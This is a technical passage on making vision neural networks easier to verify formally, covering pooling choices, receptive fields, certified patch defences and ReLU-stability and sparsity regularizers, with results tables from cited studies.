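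In an older experiment, Tran and colleagues verified VGG19, a large image classifier, and the nonlinear layers (5 max-pooling and 18 ReLU) also took most of the time, while the convolutional and fully connected layers finished quickly. For the nonlinear layers, the verifier had to solve many small optimization problems to find which value in a pooling window could be largest and which ReLU inputs could change sign. The perturbation set was only a tiny segment of the line between a photograph and an attacked version of it, which made verification far easier than if every pixel could change independently.

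### What average pooling costs a detector

Brückner and colleagues trained two versions of YOLOv3-tiny, a small YOLOv3 detector with about 8.7 million parameters, on 64 by 64 runway images, one with average pooling and one with the usual max pooling. Averaged over minimum IoUs from 0.5 to 0.95, mean average precision was 40.90% with average pooling and 41.67% with max pooling. At a minimum IoU of 0.5, the scores were 86.59% and 86.88%, respectively.

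They then tried to verify each detector on 50 images under brightness changes, with a limit of 1,800 seconds per image. The table lists the number of images proved, timed out and refuted by a counterexample, followed by the mean time.

| Brightness ε | Average pooling | Mean time | Max pooling | Mean time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 50 / 0 / 0 | 3 s | 50 / 0 / 0 | 113 s |
| 0.05 | 50 / 0 / 0 | 10 s | 48 / 2 / 0 | 556 s |
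| 0.1 | 50 / 0 / 0 | 20 s | 41 / 9 / 0 | 970 s |
| 0.3 | 50 / 0 / 0 | 56 s | 15 / 33 / 2 | 1,602 s |
| 0.5 | 47 / 0 / 3 | 90 s | 0 / 45 / 5 | 1,620 s |
| 0.8 | 36 / 0 / 14 | 106 s | 0 / 34 / 16 | 1,226 s |
| 1.0 | 28 / 0 / 22 | 104 s | 0 / 27 / 23 | 975 s |

The verifier settled every case for the average-pooling detector. At an ε of 0.1, verifying the max-pooling detector took 47 times as long on average, and the true ratio is higher because the time limit cut nine runs short. The verifier found similar numbers of counterexamples for both detectors, so the gap in proofs arose mostly because average pooling made the detector easier to verify, not because it made the detector much more robust.

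The gap was even larger for contrast changes. At a strength of 0.5, the verifier proved 49 images with average pooling and none with max pooling. Horizontal motion blur was easier to verify with both types of pooling. At a strength of 0.5, the verifier proved 50 images with average pooling, in a mean time of 32 seconds, and 49 with max pooling, in a mean time of 637 seconds. At full strength, it proved 45 with average pooling and 29 with max pooling.

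The loss of 0.77 percentage points in accuracy looks well worth these gains. However, that figure comes from one training run of each version, and the best settings that Brückner and colleagues found used 400 epochs (passes through the training data) for average pooling and 800 for max pooling. The small difference in accuracy could be due to chance, but the difference in verification time is far too large for that. They did not test a convolution with a stride of 2, which computes an output at every second position and so also shrinks the image without any approximation.

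They also used average pooling in a larger YOLOv3-tiny for 128 by 128 images and in an SSD detector with 11.3 million parameters. The fourth detector in the next table is a reduced YOLOv2 from the verification competition. Each entry gives the number of images proved, out of 50, and the mean time.

| Detector | Brightness ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.3 | ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3-tiny, 64 × 64 | 50 (20 s) | 50 (56 s) | 47 (90 s) |
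| YOLOv3-tiny, 128 × 128 | 50 (191 s) | 42 (381 s) | 40 (593 s) |
| Reduced YOLOv2 | 47 (24 s) | 28 (39 s) | 4 (10 s) |
| SSD, 128 × 128 | 40 (731 s) | 9 (458 s) | 0 (222 s) |

The verifier found counterexamples in nearly all the remaining cases, and only three, all for SSD at 0.5, timed out. The SSD network is therefore sensitive to brightness. Its average pooling did not prevent this, but it did let the verifier show that the network fails, which is also useful to an engineer.

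These are the most realistic detectors with complete proofs so far, but the tests were narrow. Each used 50 single-object images that the detector handled correctly. Even if all 50 proofs succeeded, the true proof rate could still be about 94%. Every perturbation had a single adjustable strength, so no test allowed pixels to change independently. The SSD and YOLOv3 results come from an aviation dataset built from Google Earth images, and Brückner and colleagues cropped the 64 by 64 images to keep the runway at least 10 pixels in size. The competition network used everyday photographs. None of the detectors was tested on road scenes with several vehicles and pedestrians.

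### Activations, box formulas and attention

Leaky ReLUs, like plain ones, need an approximation only when they are unstable, but the approximation is tighter because they bend less sharply. Brückner and colleagues calculate the area between the upper and lower lines for a leaky ReLU that multiplies negative inputs by 0.1, with an input between −2 and 5. The area is 15.75 with the lower line used in earlier work and 6.3 with their better choice, which is 10% less than the 7 they get for a plain ReLU.

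However, leaky ReLUs pass on some uncertainty that plain ReLUs would remove. If the input lies between −6 and −2, a plain ReLU always outputs zero, while a leaky ReLU with a slope of 0.1 outputs values between −0.6 and −0.2. Brückner and colleagues used plain ReLUs in SSD and leaky ones in YOLOv3, so their results cannot show which is better in the same network.

A verifier can convert offset intervals into box sizes and positions exactly, but the box formulas differ in how much they magnify a wide interval. In SSD and YOLOv2 the width of a box grows exponentially with its offset. If a YOLOv2 offset lies between −2 and 2, the width can be anywhere from 0.14 to 7.4 times the anchor's width. The YOLOv3 version that Brückner and colleagues used has a different formula:

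width = anchor width × (2 × sigmoid(offset))²

The same offsets now give box widths of 0.06 to 3.1 times the anchor's width, and no offset can give more than 4 times. YOLOv2 and YOLOv3 also limit how far a box's centre can move from its grid cell, while SSD does not. Such limits could be useful early in certified training, when the intervals are wide, but nobody appears to have tested this.

Attention layers are much harder to bound. An attention layer computes a weighted average of features from many positions, and the weights depend on the image, so the verifier must multiply uncertain weights by uncertain features. Suppose two positions both have a feature of exactly 5, and each weight lies between 0.2 and 0.8. The weights always add up to 1, so the true output is 5. Interval arithmetic doesn't account for this constraint and gives a range of 2 to 8. A linear method can partly account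 for it but must approximate both the products and the formula for the weights. Brückner and colleagues say that attention and anchor-free prediction heads, which newer YOLO versions use, remain highly challenging for verifiers.

| Part of the network | How bounds pass | Suggested choice |
|---|---|---|
| Convolution | Exactly | Keep |
| Batch normalization after training | Exactly, but may magnify intervals | Fold into the convolution |
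| Average pooling | Exactly | Keep |
| Max pooling | Loosely with linear relaxation; many cases to split | Average pooling or strided convolution |
| ReLU, leaky ReLU | Exactly if stable, loosely if not | Keep, and train for stability |
| Nearest or bilinear upsampling | Exactly | Keep; avoid unpooling |
| Skip connection | Exactly, though intervals lose shared terms | Keep, with linear relaxation |
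| Sigmoid or exponential box formula | Exactly for each offset interval | Convert the interval ends directly |
| Attention | Badly | Convolution, dilated where wide context is needed |

### How to calculate the receptive field

The receptive field grows with every layer that combines neighbouring positions. Let k be the width of a layer's filter and s its stride. Let r be the width of the receptive field in pixels, and let j be the distance in the original image between neighbouring outputs. Both start at 1, and each layer updates them as follows:

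r(new) = r + (k − 1) × j

j(new) = j × s

Five 3 by 3 convolutions with strides 1, 2, 1, 2 and 1 give:

| Layer | Stride | Receptive field | Distance between outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3 × 3 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 5 × 5 | 2 |
| 3 | 1 | 9 × 9 | 2 |
| 4 | 2 | 13 × 13 | 4 |
| 5 | 1 | 21 × 21 | 4 |

Each final output depends on 21 × 21 pixels with three colour channels, or 1,323 input values, whereas a 1920 × 1080 frame has more than six million.

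ReLUs and batch normalization do not change the receptive field, since they work on one position at a time. Pooling enlarges it as much as a convolution with the same kernel size and stride. Where paths meet at a skip connection, the output has the largest of their receptive fields. An attention layer that covers the whole image makes every output depend on the whole image.

The order of the strides matters because a filter that comes after a stride covers more of the original image. With strides 2, 2, 1, 1 and 1, the same five filters cover 31 by 31 pixels. Reordering the strides to 1, 1, 1, 2 and 2 reduces this to 13 by 13, but the first three layers then run at full resolution, which gives the verifier more neurons to bound. Memory can become the limit. Tran and colleagues estimate that if just 100 units in the first ReLU layer of VGG19 are unstable, the verifier needs about 2.4 gigabytes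 to store the resulting set for a single 224 by 224 image.

Dilation leaves gaps between the input positions a filter uses, which enlarges the receptive field without adding weights. A 3 by 3 filter with a dilation of 3 spans 7 by 7 positions but uses only nine of them.

Common detectors have very large receptive fields. The standard layers of YOLOv3-tiny give the coarser of its two prediction heads a receptive field of 318 pixels, so every output of that head depends on the entire 64 by 64 or 128 by 128 runway image. The proofs of Brückner and colleagues were feasible because the perturbations had so few dimensions, not because the receptive field was small.

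### A smaller problem for each output

If an output depends on a 21 by 21 crop, a verifier can ignore the rest of the image and most of the neurons without affecting the result. In the five-layer example, one final output depends on 3 by 3 positions in layer 4, 7 by 7 in layer 3, 9 by 9 in layer 2 and 19 by 19 in layer 1, a total of 500 positions. If each layer has 16 channels, the problem contains 8,000 ReLUs, compared with about 52 million when the verifier treats the full frame as one problem.

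The size of this problem depends on the network and not on the camera's resolution, but the number of problems grows with the size of the frame. The example network has 480 × 270 = 129,600 output positions, and verifying them at one second each would take 36 hours. An engineer would probably run interval bounds over the whole frame first, then use a slower verifier only on the outputs that remain undecided and matter for safety.

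In a segmentation network, the margins at one pixel depend only on that pixel's crop, but some requirements involve more than one crop. A detector, for example, must rank its boxes, so proving that the right box has the highest score requires bounds on the scores at every other position. Coarse bounds may be enough for most of these positions.

A smaller receptive field does not guarantee tighter bounds. Interval radii depend on both the number of inputs and the sizes of the weights, and training can compensate for missing context with larger weights. Experiments on classifiers in *PatchGuard* (Xiang, Bhagoji and colleagues, 2020) hint at this. *PatchGuard* capped the scores that each local region could contribute, and networks with smaller receptive fields lost more accuracy. The paper explains that fewer regions gave the correct answer in these networks, so those regions needed large scores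 to outweigh the rest.

No controlled study appears to have varied the receptive field of a detector or segmentation network and measured how many properties a bound-based verifier can then prove. The reduction in problem size from a smaller receptive field can be calculated, but the effect on certified accuracy is unknown.

### What a small patch can reach

A small receptive field also limits the damage from an adversarial patch, a small area that an attacker can fill with any pattern, for example by putting a printed sticker on a sign. Pixels inside the patch can take any value, so their intervals are very wide, but the patch cannot affect outputs whose receptive fields do not overlap it.

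For a square patch of width p, Xiang and colleagues give the greatest number of affected outputs along each side as

w = ⌈(p + r − 1) / j⌉

where the brackets mean rounding up. In the five-layer example, a patch 32 pixels wide can affect at most (32 + 21 − 1)/4 = 13 outputs along each side, or 169 of the 129,600 in a full frame.

For a segmentation network, this guarantees, without running a verifier, that every label outside the affected square stays the same for any pattern on the patch. The guarantee doesn't cover labels inside the square. A detector's raw outputs outside the square also stay the same, but its final list of boxes may still change there. The patch might create a large false box that overlaps a real one elsewhere, and the final filter could then delete the real box.

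Classifiers need an extra step because they combine all regions into one label. Brendel and Bethge (2019) built BagNet, which scores small regions separately and ignores how they are arranged (*Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*). It is a variant of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, that replaces many 3 by 3 filters with 1 by 1 filters. With 33 by 33 pixel regions, the correct label was among its top five guesses for 87.6% of ImageNet images.

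BagNet alone guarantees little, since a patch can give a few regions enormous scores. Xiang and colleagues therefore set negative scores to zero and, for each class, remove the window of regions with the highest total score, where the window is as large as the area a patch can affect. The removed window scores at least as high as the one the patch affects, so whatever the attacker does, a wrong class ends up with no more than its total outside the patch. The proof compares this limit with the lowest total that the true class can have, for every possible patch position.

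The table shows clean accuracy, then certified accuracy, for three receptive fields tested on ImageNette, an easy ten-class subset of ImageNet. A 32 by 32 patch covers about 2% of a 224 by 224 image. With a 17 by 17 receptive field, the patch can affect at most 36 of 676 regions.

| Receptive field | Patch of 1% | Patch of 2% | Patch of 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33 × 33 | 96.5% / 88.9% | 96.3% / 86.0% | 96.3% / 82.1% |
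| 17 × 17 | 95.2% / 89.0% | 95.0% / 86.7% | 94.8% / 83.0% |
| 9 × 9 | 92.1% / 85.5% | 91.8% / 82.8% | 91.5% / 79.8% |

The middle receptive field size had the highest certified accuracy for all three patches, but by only 0.1 to 0.9 percentage points. A wider field let the patch affect more regions, and a narrower one made the network less accurate even without a patch.

On CIFAR-10, Xiang and colleagues compared their BagNet defence with an earlier one that used interval bound propagation. For a patch covering 0.4% of the image, the BagNet defence had 84.5% clean accuracy and 63.8% certified accuracy. The interval method had 65.8% and 51.9%, and needed too much computation to run on larger images. For patches, limiting what each output can depend on worked better than bounding a network in which the patch could affect every output. This is weak evidence about small changes to every pixel,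 because those changes reach every receptive field, however small.

*DetectorGuard* (Xiang and Mittal, 2021) applied the idea to object detection by adding a second network to an ordinary detector. The second network has small receptive fields and estimates where objects are present, without drawing boxes. If it finds an object that none of the detector's boxes account for, the system raises an alert. If the detector finds an object that the second network misses, the system keeps the detector's box, so accuracy on clean images stays high.

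For each object that passes their analysis, Xiang and Mittal prove that no single patch within the stated limits can hide it without causing an alert. Clean performance fell by less than 1% on three datasets, including the KITTI driving dataset. The guarantee is weaker than a proof that the detector works, since the system may respond with an alert instead of a box, and a box only has to cover part of the object. It also does not cover wrong classes or false boxes. *Adversarial Patch Attacks and Defences in Vision-Based Tasks* (2022) also describes *PatchGuard++*, which detects patch attacks on image classifiers.

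### The cost of losing context

Distant objects can fit inside a small receptive field, but nearby ones often do not. A pedestrian measuring 20 by 8 pixels fits inside a 21 by 21 field. The side of a nearby truck may span hundreds of pixels, and a small crop from its middle might show only white paint. A segmentation network could confuse that crop with a wall or the sky, and a detector cannot measure a box whose edges lie outside the receptive field.

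Saha, Subramanya and colleagues (2019), in *Role of Spatial Context in Adversarial Robustness for Object Detection*, measured how much performance YOLOv2 loses when its receptive field is limited. They replaced the filters after layer 16 with 1×1 filters and tested both versions on everyday photographs. They also placed an adversarial patch covering less than 6% of the image in the corner of each photograph, away from the objects it was meant to hide.

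| Detector | Mean average precision, clean | With corner patch |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary YOLOv2 | 76.85% | 56.24% |
| YOLOv2 with 1 × 1 late filters | 59.55% | 59.57% |

The smaller receptive field removed the effect of the patch but lowered performance on clean images by 17.3 percentage points. Average precision fell sharply for large objects, from 76.96% to 43.04% for sofas and from 87.59% to 54.52% for trains. It fell less for people, from 75.41% to 66.01%, and for cars, from 79.47% to 73.98%.

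Size does not explain all the losses. Boats lost 22 points and birds 26, perhaps because water and sky help a detector recognize them. Saha and colleagues note that the experiment reduced the network's capacity as well as its receptive field. A 1 by 1 filter has a ninth as many weights as a 3 by 3 filter. The 17.3-point loss is therefore specific to this modification, and a better design might lose less.

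*Scale-Aware Trident Networks for Object Detection* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2019) separated the two effects by changing only the dilation of some filters, which kept the number of weights constant. In a detector with a ResNet-50 backbone, increasing the dilation from 1 to 3 raised average precision for large objects from 46.4% to 49.2% and lowered it for small ones from 17.4% to 16.2%. With a ResNet-101 backbone, it rose by 1.0 point for large objects and fell by 1.9 points for small ones. The best receptive field therefore depends on the size of the object. All these networks already had large receptive fields, so the results do not predict how much accuracy a detector would lose if its receptive field were reduced to 21 pixels.

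Classifier results suggest that limiting the receptive field reduces accuracy more on harder tasks. Xiang and colleagues measured 99.6% accuracy for ResNet and 95.9% for BagNet, which has a smaller receptive field, on the ten classes of ImageNette. On the full ImageNet, with 1,000 classes, the scores were 76.1% and 56.5%. Comparable measurements for segmentation seem to be missing, especially for regions that look alike up close.

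A softer method leaves the receptive field unchanged but trains the detector to rely less on distant pixels. Saha and colleagues calculated how strongly each detection depended on features at different positions and penalized influence from outside its bounding box. Precision on clean images was 76.09%, almost the same as for ordinary YOLOv2, and precision under the corner patch rose from 56.24% to 64.84%. Because distant pixels can still affect the output, the penalty provides no guarantee against patches and does not let a verifier ignore the rest of the image, although weaker connections might tighten the verifier's bounds.

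Another way to preserve context is to run a network with a small receptive field on both the original image and a reduced copy. If each pixel of the copy is the average of a 4 by 4 block, a 21 by 21 field covers 84 by 84 original pixels and still has only 1,323 inputs. The proof also applies to the copy because the blocks do not overlap, so if every original pixel may change independently by up to ε, each average may too. The copy loses fine detail, so the network would use the original for small objects and the copy for large ones. Li and colleagues similarly assign objects to branches by size, with a different dilation in each branch, but they did not try to verify the result.

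## Regularizers that make ReLUs stable and weights sparse

Engineers can reduce the number of unstable ReLUs in a network, without changing its layers, by adding penalties called regularizers to the training loss:

total loss = task loss + λ₁ × (sum of absolute weights) + λ₂ × (stability penalty)

The task loss can be the ordinary loss or the loss on images altered by an attack. The factors λ₁ and λ₂ set the weight of each penalty relative to the task loss. Training with these penalties doesn't prove anything about the network, so a verifier still has to check it afterwards. Researchers have tested these methods mainly on small image classifiers.

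### The ReLU stability loss

A ReLU whose input lies between l and u is stable if both limits have the same sign, so training could simply count the units where the signs differ. But a count has no useful gradient. Xiao and colleagues replace it with a smooth function for each unit:

stability loss = −tanh(1 + l·u)

Tanh rises from −1 to 1, so the loss is close to −1 for a clearly stable unit and close to +1 for a clearly unstable one. The table gives three examples, with the size of the gradient with respect to l. The last column shows an alternative penalty, the distance the nearer limit would have to move to reach zero.

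| l, u | State | Stability loss | Gradient for l | Distance to stability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 | Stable | −0.995 | 0.020 | 0 |
| −0.5, 0.5 | Unstable | −0.635 | 0.298 | 0.5 |
| −2, 3 | Unstable | +1.000 | 0.0005 | 2 |

The third unit has the highest loss but almost no gradient, about 550 times smaller than the second unit's. The stability loss therefore acts mostly on units that are already close to stable and does little when intervals are wide.

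The loss can also fall without making any unit stable. Dividing a unit's incoming weights and bias by ten and multiplying its outgoing weights by ten leaves the network's output unchanged. A pre-activation interval from −0.5 to 0.5 shrinks to −0.05 to 0.05, and the loss falls from −0.635 to −0.761, but the unit remains unstable. Engineers should therefore track the number of unstable units as well as the loss.

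### Where the limits come from during training

A verifier can find tight bounds l and u by solving an optimization problem for each unit, but this is too slow to repeat at every training step. Xiao and colleagues use interval bounds instead. They also developed a tighter version that multiplies the weight matrices of the two layers around an always-active ReLU, so that terms of opposite sign cancel.

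In the third layer of one digit classifier, plain intervals gave more than twice the true number of unstable units, while the improved intervals overestimated it by 37%. But the improved intervals need far more memory, so Xiao and colleagues had to reduce the batch size from 128 images to 16 to use them, and used plain intervals for their larger networks.

With loose intervals, the regularizer penalizes every unstable unit but also some stable ones, which restricts the network for no benefit. The next table shows the effect on classifiers for MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. Each entry gives certified accuracy, then the average number of unstable units.

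| ε | No stability loss | With plain intervals | With improved intervals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.58% / 278 | 94.32% / 158 | 94.33% / 101 |
| 0.2 | 86.45% / 198 | 85.54% / 217 | 89.79% / 108 |
| 0.3 | 77.99% / 161 | 76.70% / 179 | 80.68% / 102 |

At the two larger perturbations, training with a stability loss computed from plain intervals left more unstable units than training without the loss. Each result comes from a single network, so small differences may be due to chance, but the improved intervals had a clear advantage. The choice of intervals matters for detectors because they are deeper, which makes plain intervals even looser.

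### Sparse weights

The sum of absolute weights, or ℓ1 norm, is an older regularizer that drives many weights towards zero. Engineers can then prune the network by setting the smallest weights to exactly zero. Xiao and colleagues removed weights below 0.001. They also pruned ReLUs, replacing a unit with zero if it was active on fewer than 10% of training images and with the identity if it was inactive on fewer than 10%.

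They added these steps one at a time to an adversarially trained MNIST classifier with 4,804 ReLUs, at an ε of 0.1:

| Training | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Unstable ReLUs | Mean solving time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | 99.17% | 19.00% | 1,518 | 2,970 s |
| + ℓ1 | 99.00% | 82.17% | 505 | 22 s |
| + weight pruning | 98.99% | 89.13% | 503 | 12 s |
| + ReLU pruning | 98.94% | 91.58% | 278 | 6.4 s |
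| + stability loss | 98.68% | 94.33% | 101 | 0.5 s |

The first row covers 100 images with a limit of an hour each, while the other rows cover all 10,000 test images with a limit of two minutes. Even so, the two simplest steps raised certified accuracy from 19% to 89% and lowered clean accuracy by less than 0.2 points.

The ℓ1 penalty makes weights smaller, which narrows the intervals and so reduces the number of unstable units. *An analysis of optimization problems involving ReLU neural networks* (2025) cites an earlier finding that ℓ1 regularization increases the share of stable ReLUs. The penalty also pushes some weights to zero, which simplifies the linear programs that this kind of verifier solves. Weight pruning halved the solving time but hardly changed the number of unstable units, so its benefit came mostly from the simpler linear programs.

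Pruning the smallest weights may help less with other verifiers. *VNN* (Baninajjar, Rezine and Aminifar, 2024) tested digit classifiers from which other researchers had removed the smallest 10% to 90% of the weights. The pruned networks were no easier to verify than the original. The study's verifiers rely on bound propagation, and very small weights add little to a bound, which may explain the difference.

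### What the stability loss gains and costs

Across the three MNIST settings, the stability loss made solving 4 to 13 times faster and reduced clean accuracy by less than 0.5 points. At an ε of 0.1, giving the loss a heavier weight made solving 65 times faster than training without it, cut the number of unstable units by 84%, and reduced clean accuracy by 1 point.

These figures exclude the time the verifier needs to compute its own bounds and set up the problem. At an ε of 0.1, setup took 9.6 seconds without the stability loss and 5.0 seconds with it. Including setup reduces the speedup from 13-fold to about threefold.

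Most of the gain in certified accuracy came from the verifier settling cases that had previously timed out, so it does not mean that the network became more robust. Without the stability loss, the verifier certified 91.58% of the images and found counterexamples or errors on 5.55%, so the true robust accuracy was between 91.58% and 94.45%. With the loss, it was between 94.33% and 94.38%.

The cost was much higher on CIFAR-10, which is harder to classify than MNIST:

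| CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 | Without stability loss | With stability loss |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 50.69% | 40.45% |
| Accuracy under attack | 31.28% | 26.78% |
| Certified accuracy | 7.09% | 20.27% |
| Highest possible certified accuracy | 31.28% | 22.74% |
| Unstable ReLUs | 666 | 54 |

The last accuracy row gives the lower of two upper bounds on robust accuracy, one from the attack and one from the counterexamples the verifier found. Certified accuracy nearly tripled, but the network lost about 10 points of clean accuracy and may have become less robust. At 2/255, clean accuracy fell from 64.64% to 61.12%, while certified accuracy rose by only 0.4 points.

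### Keeping intervals narrow and units alive

In *Fast Certified Robust Training with Short Warmup*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2021) designed regularizers for training that minimizes an interval-based worst-case loss. They cite an earlier finding that the ReLU stability loss does not improve this kind of training.

One problem they address is that intervals explode before training has even begun. In a newly initialized network, each layer multiplies the average interval width by

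growth = (n / 2) × average absolute weight

where n is the number of inputs to each unit. The factor of one half appears because a ReLU removes half of the width on average. With Xavier initialization, a common way to choose the starting weights, the growth is √n/4. A 3 by 3 filter over 64 channels has 576 inputs, so it widens the intervals sixfold, and ten such layers would widen them about 60 million times. Shi and colleagues draw the starting weights with a standard deviation of √(2π)/n, which makes the growth exactly 1.

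Their tightness regularizer then limits the growth during training. If w₀ is the average interval width at the input and wᵢ the average width at layer i, the penalty for that layer is proportional to

max(0, τ − w₀/wᵢ)

With τ set to 0.5, the penalty starts when the intervals are more than twice as wide as at the input. It is 0.25 at four times the input width and 0.49 at a hundred times. Its gradient is small once the intervals are very wide, so it works better with good starting weights.

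The other problem is dead units, which are ReLUs that always output zero. A dead unit's output interval has zero width, whereas an active unit passes on the uncertainty in its input, so interval-based training tends to switch units off. A network with too many dead units cannot learn the task. The balance regularizer compares how much the always-active and always-inactive units contribute to the mean and variance of each layer's interval centres, and adds a penalty if one group contributes more than twice as much as the other.

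Batch normalization helps too, because it shifts the values in each layer towards zero. When Shi and colleagues removed it from their full method, the share of always-inactive units rose from 76% to 91%. They tested the parts of the method on a seven-layer CIFAR-10 classifier at an ε of 8/255, averaging five runs:

| Setup | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No batch normalization | 42.92% | 30.57% |
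| Batch normalization in every layer | 46.20% | 32.99% |
| + new starting weights | 45.41% | 32.37% |
| + starting weights and tightness | 46.92% | 33.26% |
| + starting weights and balance | 46.71% | 33.54% |
| + starting weights and both regularizers | 48.28% | 34.42% |

The regularizers improved both clean and certified accuracy and made training only about 9% slower. Engineers would apply them only during the warmup, while ε grows to its final value. The main benefit was that training took 160 epochs, compared with 2,000 or more for several earlier methods.

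### Newer stability penalties

*Training Verification-Friendly Neural Networks via Neuron Behavior Consistency* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) encourages stability without computing intervals. For each training image, an attack searches the perturbation set for the image that changes the network's internal values most. Training then makes the internal values for the two images more similar, layer by layer. This avoids loose intervals, but it checks stability at only one altered image at a time.

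The table covers a digit classifier with 1.9 million parameters, trained at an ε of 0.3 and checked with α,β-CROWN, a leading branch-and-bound verifier. Each entry gives the share of stable ReLUs, then the share of images proved within two minutes.

| ε in the proof | Stability loss | Consistency penalty | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 48.4% / 86.0% | 92.1% / 96.6% | 92.8% / 96.6% |
| 0.2 | 4.3% / 1.5% | 68.7% / 46.3% | 78.9% / 88.5% |
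| 0.3 | 0.0% / 0.0% | 52.5% / 0.0% | 53.8% / 38.9% |

Clean accuracy was 99.3%, 99.0% and 98.8%, respectively. At an ε of 0.3, the last two networks had almost the same share of stable units, but the verifier verified none of the images for one and 38.9% for the other. The share of stable units is therefore a useful warning sign but cannot replace verification.

The stability loss did much worse here than in Xiao and colleagues' experiments, which reached 80.68% at the same ε. They used a smaller network and added ℓ1 regularization and pruning. The vanishing gradient for wide intervals may also have contributed.

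*Relaxation-Informed Training of Neural Network Surrogate Models* (Tsay, 2026) proposes two penalties that keep their gradient when intervals are wide: the distance to stability from the first table and the average interval width. The tests used small regression networks with as few as two inputs, and an optimization solver searched each network for a minimum. In networks with three hidden layers, a moderate width penalty reduced the number of unstable units from 75 to between 32 and 43 on two of the test functions. Across the experiments, solving was up to 10,000 times faster.

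Very light penalties reduced the prediction error, while heavy ones increased it several times over. Both penalties made training roughly 1.4 to 3 times slower. Tsay found the older stability loss consistently less effective, but compared the penalties at the same numerical weights. The stability loss cannot exceed 1 per unit and barely changed the prediction error at any weight, so a heavier weight might have reduced the difference.

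*Training for Verification* (2024) also trains for stability, and according to Liu and colleagues it does this by shifting the biases of unstable units.

### Making a finished network sparse

Baninajjar and colleagues start from a trained network and replace its weights one layer at a time. For each layer, a linear program looks for the smallest sum of absolute weights and biases that satisfies these conditions on every validation image:

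- each ReLU in this layer and later ones stays in the same state, active or inactive
- each output of the layer stays within a set tolerance of its old value
- the network still predicts the same class

Fixing the ReLU states makes the whole problem linear. Even with a tolerance of zero, the program can find a much sparser solution, because a unit that takes a 28 by 28 pixel digit as input has 784 weights and a bias, and 200 validation images cannot determine that many values. This freedom is also a risk, because nothing constrains the network to behave as before on other images.

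The tests used 200 MNIST images. At an ε of 0.02, DeepPoly, a verifier based on linear relaxation, proved robustness for 13.5% of the images with the original network of five layers of 100 units and 74.5% with the sparse one. For eight layers of 200 units, the share rose from 0.5% to 22%. The largest reported gain on MNIST, a factor of 76, is an increase from one image to 76.

An exact verifier showed that the smallest network had also become more robust. Of 1,800 combinations of an image and a wrong label, it proved 41 safe for the original network and 1,237 for the sparse one. Timeouts fell from 954 to 288. In 269 cases, the original network had a counterexample but the verifier proved the sparse one safe.

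Each network took between 40 seconds and about 10 minutes to process. Accuracy stayed close to the original at a tolerance of zero, but at 0.3 it fell from above 90% to about 80% for a large network. The researchers attribute this drop to too few validation images for the network's size. In networks that detect epileptic seizures, accuracy fell from 85.7% to 82.5%, but up to 24 times as many cases could be proved.

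The method would be difficult to apply to a full detector. A 3 by 3 layer with 256 input and 512 output channels has about 1.2 million weights, and every validation image adds a condition for each ReLU in that layer and all later ones.

### How to choose the weights

Xiao and colleagues set the ℓ1 penalty first and then searched for a suitable weight for the stability loss. An engineer could adapt their procedure as follows:

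1. Train without regularizers. On held-out images, record clean accuracy, accuracy under attack, the number of unstable units in each layer and the share of cases proved within a fixed time.
2. Increase λ₁ until clean accuracy starts to fall, and keep the highest value that does no harm. Xiao and colleagues settled on 0.00002 for MNIST and 0.00001 for CIFAR-10. Then prune the smallest weights and measure again.
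3. Start with a small ε and increase it gradually, so that the intervals are narrow enough to give the stability loss a gradient. To save time, add the loss only near the end. On CIFAR-10, Xiao and colleagues used it for just the last fifth of training.
4. Try several values of λ₂, each a few times larger than the last. Choose the one that proves the most cases within the accuracy loss that the application can accept.

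The right weight for the penalty depends on whether the code sums the penalty over all units or averages it. Xiao and colleagues gave every ReLU's penalty the same weight, 0.00012 for MNIST at an ε of 0.1. Over 4,804 units, this adds at most 0.58 to the loss. With six million units, the same weight could add more than 700 and overwhelm the task loss. Averaging the penalty within each layer makes the weight easier to transfer between networks.

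Several signs show that a penalty is too strong or is not working:

- **Dead units.** The number of unstable units falls mainly because more units always output zero, and clean accuracy falls too.
- **Lost capacity.** Accuracy under attack falls as certified accuracy rises, as in the CIFAR-10 experiment. A heavier penalty can then leave fewer robust cases to prove.
- **Stability only on training images.** Held-out images have many more unstable units than training images. More varied training images or a lighter penalty may help.
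- **Stability only at small ε.** Most units are stable at 0.1 but not at the value that the proof needs, as with the stability loss in the experiments of Liu and colleagues.

Pruning a detector can remove ReLUs that it needs to recognize rare classes. The rule that removes a ReLU active on fewer than 10% of images comes from a dataset in which each digit makes up about a tenth of the images. In road scenes, a ReLU that responds only to pedestrians could be active far less often, and the rule would remove it. Engineers should measure accuracy separately for rare classes and small objects after every pruning step.

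All these methods produce a new network, so earlier test results no longer apply to it. *Harnessing Neuron Stability to Improve DNN Verification* (2024) instead leaves the network unchanged. As its verifier divides the perturbation set into cases, it looks for units that become stable within each case.

### Millions of ReLUs

The standard YOLOv3-tiny has about 5.9 million activation units for a 416 by 416 image, and nearly half of them are in the first layer. Segmentation networks can have more, because they return to full resolution. A single layer with 64 channels at 512 by 512 pixels has 16.8 million.

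In the best MNIST network at an ε of 0.1, about 2% of the ReLUs were unstable. The same share in YOLOv3-tiny would be about 125,000 units, and even 0.1% would be about 5,900. *Clip-and-Verify* (2025) notes that each unstable ReLU removed halves the worst-case number of cases, but removing 100,000 of the 125,000 would still leave up to 2^25,000 cases. Regularizers alone therefore cannot make exact verification of the whole image practical for such a perturbation set.

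These regularizers are more promising for verifying one output at a time. The earlier example with a 21 by 21 receptive field had 8,000 ReLUs for each output. If 2% were unstable, the verifier would have to handle about 160 unstable ReLUs, close to the number in the classifiers that Xiao and colleagues verified in seconds. A small receptive field and a stability penalty therefore complement each other.

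Computing the bounds also becomes a bottleneck. For a six-layer MNIST classifier with 48,064 ReLUs, Xiao and colleagues' verifier took 0.27 seconds to solve each problem but 157 seconds to set it up. Bound propagation on graphics processors is faster than the linear programs they used, but its running time still grows with the number of units. Engineers could reduce this time during training by computing the penalty on random crops as large as the receptive field.

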